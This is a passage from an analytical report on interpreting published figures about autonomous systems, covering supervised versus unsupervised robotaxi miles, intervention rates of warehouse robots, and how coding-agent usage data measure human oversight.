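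Tesla's Bay Area service is easier to classify because a driver supervises every ride. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists it as "Safety Driver" and six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida as "Ramping Unsupervised". In a February 2026 filing that DSHR's Blog discusses, Tesla told California's regulator that a licensed driver must be at the wheel and watching the road, with remote operators as a second layer. Tesla argued that this arrangement makes its service more reliable than Waymo's, citing the San Francisco blackout.

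California doesn't class Tesla's service as autonomous, so Tesla files no trip data for it there. Leaving these trips out is correct when counting unsupervised rides, but it would make an estimate of how many people ride in cars that Tesla markets as robotaxis too low.

### What Tesla's mileage totals include

Tesla has published several mileage totals, and only some of them separate supervised from unsupervised driving.

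| Date | Miles | Tesla's description | Was a monitor or driver aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250,000 | Austin service to date | Yes, for every mile |
| End of June 2026 | About 2.4 million | Paid miles to date | Yes, for most miles |
| July 22, 2026 | 380,000 | Unsupervised miles to date | No |
| September 3, 2026 | 1 million | Unsupervised miles to date | No |
| Week to October 18, 2026 | 438,000 | Austin, no safety monitor | No |
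| December 2, 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous" miles to date | Tesla didn't specify |

ArenaEV reported that a monitor sat in the car for all 250,000 miles in the first row, ready to stop it. But the summary attached to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) calls the same miles "unsupervised," perhaps because the driver's seat was empty.

BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles*, an accessory seller's account of the quarter, gives a June total of 2.4 million paid miles, which fits the scale of the chart in Tesla's quarterly update. That chart combines all paid miles in a single line. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* gives the unsupervised figure from the earnings call three weeks later. Together, the two figures imply that no more than 16% of the paid miles were unsupervised (380,000 ÷ 2.4 million). The share at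 the end of June was probably lower, because the 380,000 includes three more weeks of driving.

Dow (2026) notes in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla took more than a year to reach 380,000 miles, then added 620,000 in about six weeks. Tesla claims "zero notable incidents" without defining "notable", and Dow disputes the claim because government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May. But Tesla had already reported 14 crashes by February, when nearly all its miles had a monitor aboard. Most of the 17 therefore happened during supervised driving and can't be compared with the 380,000 unsupervised miles.

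In October Tesla began publishing safety reports. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, the first one covered 4.99 million kilometers in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California through October 18. That is 3.1 million miles. Including California would suggest that the total mixes in miles with a driver at the wheel, but the sums don't allow it to include all of Tesla's supervised driving:

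Paid miles through June: 2.4 million
Unsupervised miles from July 22 to September 3: 0.62 million
Unsupervised miles in the best week by October: 0.56 million
Total: 3.58 million

The miles driven in these three periods alone total more than 3.1 million. If the report covers only unsupervised driving, Tesla's cars averaged about 330,000 miles a week after September 3 (2.1 million ÷ 6.4 weeks). That average is plausible because it falls between the August rate of about 100,000 miles a week and the total for October's best week.

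The report listed no injuries, while human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes over the same distance. By the rule of three, a count of zero is consistent with a long-run average of up to three, so Tesla's cars would have at least two-thirds fewer injury crashes than human drivers if the human benchmark is sound. Critics look at a wider set of crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles in recent federal data. The same data include five interventions by remote operators.

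The December milestone is harder to interpret because it may include supervised rides or tests from before the service opened, as Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Getting from 3.1 million to 10 million in 45 days requires an average of about 1.07 million miles a week, nearly twice the best week by October. Weekly mileage must have grown by about 18% a week if every mile was unsupervised, but only about 8% if the total also includes the roughly 2 million supervised paid miles from before July. Tesla said in July that its unsupervised mileage had been growing at a double-digit weekly rate for months, so either reading is possible.

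### What a crowdsourced tracker can check

Outsiders can check who is in the cars using sightings and ride logs that the public submits to Robotaxi Tracker, the volunteer project behind the count of 32 cars. In August 2026 its creator, Ethan McKanna, reported that all 170 Tesla rides logged in Austin over two weeks had run without a monitor, in 54 different cars. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* discloses that McKanna had spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. The count therefore isn't fully independent of Tesla, though riders on Reddit and X gave similar accounts. Bonk (2026) was appropriately cautious in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

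None of the 170 rides had a monitor, so if they were a random sample, the rule of three would put the supervised share below 1.8% (3 ÷ 170). But rides in the same car aren't independent, because a car set up to run without a monitor will probably do so all week. Treating each car as one observation raises the limit to 5.6% (3 ÷ 54). The volunteers who log rides may also seek out driverless cars. Even so, if half of Tesla's Austin rides still had monitors, the log would probably include some of them.

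The log is a poor measure of volume. It has one ride per car every four or five days (170 ÷ 54 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.22 a day). If each car gave ten rides a day, the volunteers recorded about 2% of them.

It also can't detect help from outside the car. Two days before the tracking news, Electrek reported that a rider had filmed a Tesla in Austin slowly approaching a line of plastic posts, reversing, then driving through them. The driver's seat was empty, but nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote worker approved the maneuver.

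The tracker's fleet counts need more care than its ride logs. A week earlier, the site had shown 28 unsupervised Teslas across six markets. McKanna then changed the data sources and found nearly twice as many in Austin alone, so part of the increase came from better detection.

Robotaxi Tracker's growth chart measures different things for Tesla and Waymo. According to the April 2026 version of the site's *Methodology*, a car enters the database after a volunteer submits its license plate and a photo, and an administrator approves them. The Tesla line adds up cars by the date someone first spotted them, so it misses cars that nobody has seen and doesn't fall when Tesla retires one. The Waymo line uses fleet sizes from company statements and news outlets.

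A federal estimate offers a rough check. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones, put the number of Tesla robotaxis at 1,000 in October. The tracker had more than 1,300 by December 2. These are close enough to be compatible with a growing fleet. Dividing miles by vehicles gives

Tesla: 558,000 miles a week ÷ 1,000 cars ÷ 7 ≈ 80 miles per car per day
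Waymo: 3,900,000 miles a week ÷ 3,791 cars ÷ 7 ≈ 147 miles per car per day

Tesla's cars thus drove about half as many miles each as Waymo's, although 1,000 is a round estimate and may include cars that weren't yet in service. Comparing only fleet sizes would have put Tesla at about a quarter of Waymo's scale, but it drove a seventh as many miles.

### Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide and Zoox

The largest Chinese services are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports an index from the firm Autnmy AI that placed the three second, third and fourth in June 2026, behind Waymo and ahead of Tesla. They ranked high because of their growth outside the United States, where they offer paid rides with Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab. Because the ranks reflect expansion into new countries, they can't be converted into numbers of rides.

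Partnerships can also lead to double counting. If a customer books a WeRide car through Uber, both companies can truthfully include the trip in their totals, so someone adding up company announcements would count it twice.

New Market Pitch's *Is Tesla losing the robotaxi race today?* credits Baidu with about 137 million "fully driverless" miles, compared with nearly 200 million for Waymo. "Fully driverless" normally means that no safety driver is in the car, but someone could still be watching from an office. That possibility matters more in China than in the United States. Under the staffing rule that Human Progress describes, each remote worker is assigned three cars and could watch them all on a single screen, which would make the rides supervised. Waymo has 43 cars per agent, too many for one person to watch continuously.

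To judge the total driverless distance reported by any of the three Chinese companies, a reader needs to know what the company's permit required of remote staff and whether that requirement changed while that distance was being driven. The unit also matters because Chinese companies usually report kilometers, and reading 100 million kilometers as miles overstates the distance by 61%.

*Robotaxi tracker* (2026), an anonymous compilation unconnected with McKanna's project, reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had more than 350,000 riders since its 2025 launch in Las Vegas. If "riders" means people carried, and Zoox's cars carry 1.4 people per trip as Waymo's do, that is about 250,000 rides. If it means different individuals, and each rode three times, it is about 750,000 rides (350,000 × 3 ÷ 1.4). Either way, the total since launch is of the same order as one or two weeks of Waymo's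 service. Zoox files trip data with the state in California, and those filings are a better basis for comparison than a count of riders.

### When an observer comes back

Human supervision can also increase after a driverless launch. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer in that seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck maker PACCAR had requested the observer because of prototype parts in its vehicles. Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety and that the software still did all the driving.

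Runs with an observer aboard were supervised, so Aurora's unsupervised volume on those trucks fell even though its software was no less capable. The company could still report the distance as driverless because no human drove. Comparing an Aurora total with Waymo's therefore requires first separating the runs with an observer from those without one.

The episode also makes it harder to infer an operator's confidence from its decision. As the trucks' manufacturer, PACCAR had its own reasons to worry about a failure. When several companies share the risk, the most cautious one may decide whether a human stays, in which case the decision is weak evidence of the software developer's confidence.

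The choice of unit also matters more when the comparison includes trucks. Dallas and Houston are about 240 miles apart, so one freight run between them covers the same distance as about 56 Waymo rides in California, which average 4.25 miles. Counting miles therefore favors the truck operator, while counting tasks favors the taxi company. Neither measure adjusts for the difference between interstate and city driving.

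### The comparison in one table

| Figure | Unit | Who was in the vehicle | Did the public pay? | Operating domain | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: over 500,000 a week | Rides | Passengers only | Yes | Parts of US cities; no freeways since mid-November 2026 | Waymo; California collects data on its share |
| Tesla, Austin: 438,000 in a week | Miles | No monitor aboard | Not specified | Austin | Tesla |
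| Tesla, all paid miles: 2.4 million to June 2026 | Miles | A monitor or driver for most miles | Yes | Texas and the Bay Area | Tesla, through BASENOR |
| Tesla: 10 million to December 2026 | Miles | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Tesla |
| Apollo Go: about 137 million | Miles | No safety driver; remote watching possible | Not specified | Not specified | New Market Pitch |
| Zoox: over 350,000 since launch | Riders | Not specified | Not specified | Las Vegas and later markets | An anonymous compilation |
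| Aurora, after the observer's return | Miles | An observer in the driver's seat | Freight customers did | Dallas to Houston | Aurora |

Only the first two rows are close to comparable, and only if Waymo's rides are replaced with its Austin mileage for the same weeks. An entry of "not specified" is a reason to look for a better figure, because filling the gap with the most natural assumption can add supervised miles to driverless totals.

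### The case against one industry total, and the case for it

Adding the operators' miles together to avoid these disputes can hide growth in unsupervised driving. In New Market Pitch's round numbers, Tesla's customers had driven some 9 to 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which requires the driver to supervise. Adding Waymo's 200 million and Baidu's 137 million gives a total of about 9.8 billion "autonomous" miles, of which 97% are supervised. If Waymo and Baidu both doubled their mileage, the total would rise by only 3.4%, the same rise that Tesla's customers could produce by using their software slightly more.

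A total that counts only driverless rides can also mislead if the companies in it change. Our World in Data adds up passenger-miles for all approved robotaxi companies in California. The series included Cruise until it stopped operating in late 2023, and has since contained only Waymo. Its title still refers to the state's driverless taxis, but the series can't be used to compare Waymo's recent growth with the industry's.

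There is still a good argument for pooling operators' counts, because a single company's count can fall without machines in general becoming less able to work alone. A regulator may suspend the company's permit, a supplier may ask for an observer, or a storm may close its biggest city. If the lost customers move to a rival's driverless cars, the pooled total will change little, as it should.

How much pooling helps depends on the operators' sizes. Suppose that each operator's growth fluctuates independently by the same typical amount, σ, and that operator i has a share sᵢ of the total. The pooled total then fluctuates by

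σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

With four equal operators, the pooled fluctuation is half of σ. But Waymo's 3.90 million weekly miles and Tesla's 558,000 give shares of 87.5% and 12.5%, so pooling the two gives 0.88σ, a reduction of only about 12%. Waymo still accounts for most of the US total, so a freeway ban on Waymo would reduce that total by nearly the same percentage as Waymo's own miles.

Adding Chinese operators would help more, because Baidu's mileage is closer to Waymo's and California's decisions don't bind Chinese regulators. Using the cumulative totals for Waymo and Baidu as rough weights gives 0.72σ. But Chinese operators' remote supervision is also the hardest to compare. Pooling also can't average out shocks that affect every operator at once, such as a terrible crash that turns the public against driverless cars.

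A usable industry total would include only tasks with the same unit and the same supervision label, and would show each operator's share. To measure growth, it should compare the same operators at both dates, so that a newcomer's existing rides don't look like a sudden increase. An operator that shuts down has to stay in the group with a count of zero, because dropping it would overstate the industry's growth.

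## How to read warehouse robot figures

Amazon has deployed its millionth robot and employs about 1.5 million people, according to GeekWire. The robot count is much weaker evidence of autonomy than a count of driverless taxi rides, because it measures machines rather than completed tasks, and because most of the machines do a job that companies automated before modern AI.

That job is carrying shelves. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose vehicles brought shelves of goods to human pickers, according to The Robot Report. Ten years later Amazon had more than 520,000 such drive units. If it still has at least that many, they make up over half of the million. Amazon says the current model, Hercules, also fetches shelves, and an employee takes the item off. The vehicles navigate by barcodes that Amazon places on the floor. New routing software called DeepFleet has made their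 travel 10% more efficient, but large fleets already worked without it.

The trips made by Amazon's shelf-carrying robots may well be unsupervised, and if so, they count toward unsupervised deployment volume. But Amazon could double the number of these robots without any of them making a new kind of decision.

### What the robot has to decide

Warehouse jobs differ greatly in how much they leave to the machine. The table runs roughly from the least to the most.

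| Job | What the robot must work out | What people or the site settle for it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying shelves | A route | Floor markers show the way; a person picks the item |
| Unloading trucks | Which box to take next and how to grip it | Staff bring the robot to the trailer; the load is mostly boxes |
| Sorting packages | Which package to lift from a pile, and where to attach the suction cups | A belt delivers the pile and stops; the goods are already packed |
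| Picking varied items | How to grip one product among many, including unfamiliar ones | The order specifies the product |
| Stowing | Which item fits in which bin, and how to make room for it | A person first removes damaged or unsuitable items |

Companies often advertise picking robots by the range of products they handle. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that a robot from the German company Sereact picks any product without training at MS Direct, a Swiss logistics company, and paid for itself in nine months. MS Direct's total of more than 32 million items a year is for the whole company, not the robot. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes two AI models in industrial use: Covariant's RFM-1, which learned from millions of real picks and can handle new objects, and Ambi Robotics' PRIME-1, which is for parcels. A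 buyer would still need to know how often a person has to help the robots.

### Four measures, and robots per attendant

To judge how well a robot picks items alone, a reader needs its picks per hour, success rate, interventions per thousand picks, and the share of the site's item range that it handles. A company that publishes only one of these figures can improve it while making the others worse, for example by slowing the robot down.

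The intervention rate determines how many robots one attendant can look after. Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour, completes 99% of them without help, and needs one minute of an attendant's time for each of the others:

600 picks × 1% = 6 interventions an hour
6 interventions × 1 minute = 6 minutes of attention per robot per hour
60 minutes ÷ 6 minutes = 10 robots per attendant

At a 99.9% success rate, the robot needs 0.6 interventions an hour, and one person can attend to about 100 robots. The success rate has risen by less than one percentage point, but the labor per pick has fallen by 90%.

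Ten robots is a ceiling, because it keeps the attendant busy every minute. In practice several robots sometimes stop together and have to wait. If stoppages come at random and the length of a visit varies around an average of one minute, a standard queueing formula gives the share of time the attendant is idle:

idle share = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] × rᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N

N is the number of robots, and r is the stoppage rate multiplied by the average visit length, or 6 per hour × 1/60 hour = 0.1. With ten robots the idle share is 0.215, and the average number running is (1 − 0.215) ÷ 0.1, or about 7.9, so a manager who runs the full ceiling of ten loses about a fifth of their output. With five robots, an average of about 4.4 are running.

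### Amazon's package-sorting arms

The example assumes that every failed pick needs a person, which isn't true of Robin, Amazon's first robotic arm. Robin uses suction cups to lift packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and put them on mobile robots.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, trained a model on about 395,000 past picks to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Its inputs included the package's height, how flat its surface was and how many suction cups would touch it. The robot arms tried the picks rated most likely to succeed first. Using this system, the fleet handled up to 5 million packages a day and more than 200 million during the study, with a 98% success rate.

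The same paper gives lower success rates for a controlled comparison across the fleet. The comparison covered six ways of choosing picks, with about 1.16 million attempts each, and success rates ranged from 90.6% to 93.7%. The paper doesn't explain why these rates are lower. On a day with 5 million picks, a 98% success rate means 100,000 failures and a 93.7% rate means about 314,000, so using the lower rate roughly triples the estimated number of failures.

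A later experiment shows why neither number is an intervention rate. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), by Li, Keipour and colleagues, reports on 2 million picks in test cells resembling Robin's. Half used the existing software, and half used a model that made small corrections to the position and angle of the suction cups. The model reduced missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%.

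When the arm misses, the package may stay on the belt or fall back onto it, and the arm can try again. If the package falls outside the belt, it can block the cell, and a person has to deal with it. The published rate combines the two outcomes. If every miss needed a person, there would be 18 interventions per thousand picks, and at 600 picks an hour one attendant could cover at most five robots. If only one miss in ten needed a person, there would be 1.8 interventions per thousand picks, and one attendant could cover at most 55 robots.

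A success rate of 98.2%, calculated by subtracting the 1.80% of missed picks from 100%, would also leave out two other kinds of failure. In 4.48% of cases the software found no pick that the arm could make without a collision or an impossible movement, and in 0.89% the arm lifted more than one package. Without the new model, the first rate was almost the same and the second was slightly lower, at 0.84%.

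### Amazon's stowing robot

Stowing is harder because the robot has to fit an item into a crowded fabric bin with elastic bands across the front. Amazon's workers do this more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had done it more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse. One machine pulls the bands aside while another slides a thin metal plank into the bin, pushes the contents over and feeds the new item into the gap.

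People checked the outcome of 100,000 consecutive attempts.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Does a person have to put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| The item went in correctly | 85.9% | No |
| The robot kept hold of the item and sent it back for another try | 9.3% | No |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% | Yes |
| Another fault, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 0.8% | Usually |
| The robot damaged an item | 0.2% | Yes |

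The robot failed in 14.1% of attempts, but only about a third of those failures left a defect for someone to fix. That is 48 defects per thousand attempts. In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor, so

224 ÷ 85.9% ≈ 261 attempts an hour
261 × 4.83% ≈ 12.6 defects an hour

or one about every five minutes for each robot. If each takes a minute to fix, one person could keep up with at most four robots.

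The robot also needs someone to feed it. A worker checks each item, keeps back those the robot can't take, such as liquids, and supplies three robots. Together, the three stow 672 items an hour and create about 38 minutes of repair work, so they need 1.63 workers in all:

672 items ÷ 1.63 workers ≈ 412 items per worker-hour

That is 1.7 times the manual rate. Counting the feeder but not the repairs would give 2.8 times. The one-minute repair time is an assumption, and neither figure includes maintenance staff.

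Hourly rates from short tests can also make a robot look faster than it usually is. In one trial, a single cell stowed 308 items an hour with the existing software and 326 with a newer version, both far above the monthly average of 224.

The human check of the results also matters. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of robots controlled by general AI models, reports that automatic success detectors tend to report success too often. *Visual Foresight for Robotic Stow* (2026), a follow-up by Amazon researchers, explains that continuous video is impractical at warehouse scale, so production records usually contain only pictures from before and after each stow. These pictures can show that an item is in its bin but not whether an employee pushed it in, so measuring the intervention rate requires a separate log.

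### Fifty million boxes

Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) puts the fleet's current volume at about 800,000 boxes a week. Boxes unloaded are a better measure than the number of robots because each box is a completed task for a paying customer.

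Counting boxes leaves out some human work. Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics* describes staff at the logistics company DHL using an iPad to move the Stretch robot from its charger to the dock door, after which it unloads by itself. An older article in Plastics Technology describes an operator driving Stretch into the trailer and handling problems that need a person. If a trailer holds 1,000 boxes, unloading 800,000 boxes a week involves 800 such setups.

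Boston Dynamics' *Automate Trailer and Container Unloading* promises "minimal human intervention" and says the robot can recover fallen boxes. "Minimal" could mean one intervention per trailer or one per hundred trailers, and the labor costs would be very different.

The volume can at least be compared with the robot's speed. DHL's Stretch unloads 700 cases an hour, so

800,000 boxes ÷ 700 an hour ≈ 1,140 robot-hours a week

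Seven robots working around the clock could do that, or 29 working 40 hours a week. Boston Dynamics names 11 customers, several of them very large, so the fleet probably has more robots than that. If so, the robots either spend much of their time waiting for trailers or work well below the advertised speed. Neither would make them less autonomous, but either would show that the number of robots and their top speed are poor predictors of how much work they do.

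### Humanoids

Robot counts are even less informative for humanoids. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor newsletter, cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. Zhou put the number doing actual work in the low thousands and said customers had bought most of the others for entertainment.

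The best-documented job is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility, lifts plastic storage totes from mobile robots and places them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024. GXO reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes so far, an eighth of what the Stretch fleet unloads in a week.

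That total is a minimum, so the pace calculated from it is too. If GXO's count began with the contract, the robots had averaged at least about 115 totes a day by late October 2026 (100,000 ÷ 870 days). Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, which would mean at least 38 totes a day per robot.

Agility also reports 65,000 hours of operation, but dividing the totes by those hours would be a mistake because the hours cover all of its customers and the totes cover only one site. Its accuracy figure for GXO, about 98% "while on-task", excludes any time when the robot was stopped. Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody has published totes per robot per hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person.

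Without that share, we can't calculate how many attendants Digit needs. Financial results suggest that the work is still at an early stage. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, and GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said GXO had not yet made a return on its humanoids. Agility describes its deployments as "proven" and "active", while The Robot Report calls them commercial trials.

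Even the number of robots is uncertain. The parts maker Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three Digit robots worked in its US plants, while Agility's slides gave the number as eight.

*ROSA* (2026), a paper on running AI models for fleets of factory robots, reports that humanoids from the company Figure have handled sheet metal and done other production jobs for BMW. The paper treats this work as an early version of a "robot factory", in which people supervise the robots and handle the exceptions. To judge how much the robots did alone, a reader would need to know how many parts they loaded and how many times someone stepped in.

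*BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that a newer model, Figure 03, took over parts sequencing at BMW's Spartanburg plant in June 2026, arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. But eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW's humanoid work there and in Leipzig as testing. A robot can do real work during a test, so readers can learn more from who was supervising it than from whether the work was called a test.

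Readers can't tell from GXO's tote total whether staff stood by with a stop button, or whether a remote worker drove the robot through difficult moments. Until GXO or Agility discloses this, the total is evidence that the robot moved totes, but not that it did so unsupervised.

A Chinese factory trial comes closer to a usable result. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate on that task was probably below 0.13% (3 ÷ 2,283). However, the trial covered only one shift on one job, and the absence of errors doesn't rule out human help.

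Many of the largest figures for humanoid robots are for planned deployments. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the rollout would take four years and depends on successful trials. Agility's order for 1,000 of its new Digit 5 robots comes from a single customer with ties to the company, and Agility had built about ten of them by November. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports a smaller expansion, which is more informative because GXO has already seen how Digit performs.

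### When the building does part of the work

A skeptic can object that companies build warehouses around their robots, so high volume shows that the site is well engineered. Floor barcodes make navigation easy, a stationary belt makes packages easier to grip, and a worker removes liquids before they reach the stowing robot. Exotec, which sells warehouse robots, warns that projects can disappoint when a business fails to fit the robots into its existing systems and work routines, according to MHW Magazine's *Robots alone will not fix warehouse operations, says Exotec* (2026).

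Amazon's stowing data support the objection. The robot left a defect in 3.6% of attempts when it could use free space, but in 9.7% when it had to push other items aside. The same robot would therefore have a lower defect rate in a warehouse with emptier shelves. Hudson and colleagues also estimate that using robots only for the top rows would make human workers 4.5% faster, because they would no longer need stepladders. That would be a sensible use of the robots, but it wouldn't show that they had become more capable.

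Test results depend on the setup too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found that reported success rates for GPT-6 Astra on the same 42 robot tasks ranged from 22% to 85%, depending on the software around the model and the rules of the test.

The best reply is to hold the site constant and look at the range of items. Suppose a robot handles 60% of a warehouse's items with 2 interventions per thousand picks, and a year later handles 80%. If the overall rate is still 2 and the original items need as much help as before, the added items also need only 2 per thousand. If the overall rate has risen to 5, and picks are spread evenly across the items, the rate x for the added items is

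(60 × 2 + 20 × x) ÷ 80 = 5, so x = 14

In that case the robot does more kinds of work but needs seven times as much help with the new ones. A growing range of work at a steady intervention rate is real progress, unless the company has repackaged the goods or rebuilt the site to suit the robot.

Working in surroundings that nobody prepared is stronger evidence of autonomy. Digit 5 is meant to work outside safety fences (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*), which would remove one of the special arrangements humanoids have needed. Stretch already works with some unprepared conditions, because other companies load the trailers and the robot needs no advance list of box sizes. Its 50 million boxes would be strong evidence of autonomy if Boston Dynamics published how often someone had to climb into the trailer.

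## How to read usage data from software agents

A software agent's work doesn't divide into clear units the way taxi rides or boxes unloaded from a trailer do. "Fix the login page" could be one task or a dozen, and an agent might do it in a single run or over an afternoon of exchanges with its user. Companies tend to publish whatever their systems already record, so figures that all seem to describe how much agents do can count quite different things.

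### One job, many counts

| Unit | What it counts | How it can rise without more finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Fragments of text that a model reads and writes | The model becomes wordier |
| Actions, or tool calls | Single steps, such as opening a file or running a command | The agent takes a longer route to the same result |
| Turns | Stretches of work between two human inputs | The user splits one request into several |
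| Sessions | Whole conversations with an agent | The user starts a new conversation about the same job |
| Agent workdays | Hours that agents run, divided by eight | The agent waits for a slow test |
| Accounts | People who have signed up | People sign up and never return |
| Merged changes | Code changes that a project has accepted | A developer divides one change into several |
| Finished tasks | Jobs that a person or program has judged complete | The judge becomes more lenient |

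Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a sense of how far these units diverge. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn Claude takes around 10 actions and writes 2,400 words on average, so

1 session ≈ 4 turns ≈ 40 actions ≈ 9,600 words of output

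The session may end with one merged change, several or none.

Token spending is the easiest of these units to collect but among the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day, based on list prices for outside developers. The October figure was $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributes such increases partly to more expensive models and to changes in how the models and the software around them behave. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed that an earlier jump, in late July, came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

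Other measures of the same researchers' work grew much less. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on OpenAI's charts, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that experiments per researcher had almost leveled off while token use soared. The extra tokens could still have been useful, because experiments also need computing power, which may have been the scarcer resource. But anyone who used spending to estimate completed research would have seen a boom that doesn't appear in the experiment count.

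Agent workdays have a similar weakness. In mid-August OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against concluding from the 3.1 figure that research had become three times faster, since it measures running time.

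### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each step an agent takes, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or check the result afterwards. Usage data record some of these kinds of supervision more completely than others.

| What the person does | What the data show | Label under the rule for tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | Every request and answer | Supervised |
| Watches, ready to interrupt | Interruptions, but not silent watching | Supervised |
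| Checks the result before it takes effect | Often nothing, because the review happens in another program | Supervised |
| Checks the result after it takes effect | Often nothing | Unsupervised, or assisted if someone stepped in earlier |

An unwatched turn can belong to a supervised task. Suppose a developer switches on auto-approve and leaves an agent to work alone for 40 minutes on a code change that a colleague must accept before it goes live. The turn-length data will include all 40 minutes, even though none of the agent's code can reach a customer without a person's consent. Turn length measures how long people leave agents alone, not how much of the agents' work goes live unchecked.

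Checking afterwards is much more useful for software agents than for driverless taxis. A reviewer can reject an agent's bad code before anyone runs it, but once a taxi has passed a school bus, nobody can undo it. Letting an agent work unwatched for a long turn therefore requires less trust than letting a taxi drive unwatched for the same length of time.

### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, is the most detailed public account of how much freedom people give agents. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. It also sees requests from customers who build their own agents on its models, but only as isolated tool calls that it can't reliably join into sessions.

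Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from the moment Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Both figures describe the same product in the same months. At four turns per session, a turn at or above the 99.9th percentile occurs about once in 250 sessions. The claim that agents now work alone for 45 minutes would be true of those rare turns, but the typical turn was no longer than before.

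After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work. New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users work as before. Suppose 0.1% of existing users' turns last more than 45 minutes, and newcomers add an equal number of turns, of which only 0.02% last that long. The combined share is 0.06%, so the 99.9th percentile drops below 45 minutes. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* reports that the percentile recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

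Turn length can also fall because an agent has improved. A faster model finishes sooner, as does an agent that divides its work among several helpers running at once. Turns get shorter too when an agent has the judgment to stop and ask instead of guessing and continuing. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

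The data from customers' own agents cover a wider range of work. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The other 270,000 or so showed no sign of a human. The true number could be higher, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But the count may also overstate unsupervised use, since customers may review the work later in systems that Anthropic can't observe, and some of the calls were probably tests.

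Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, so the overall averages are weak evidence about agents in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

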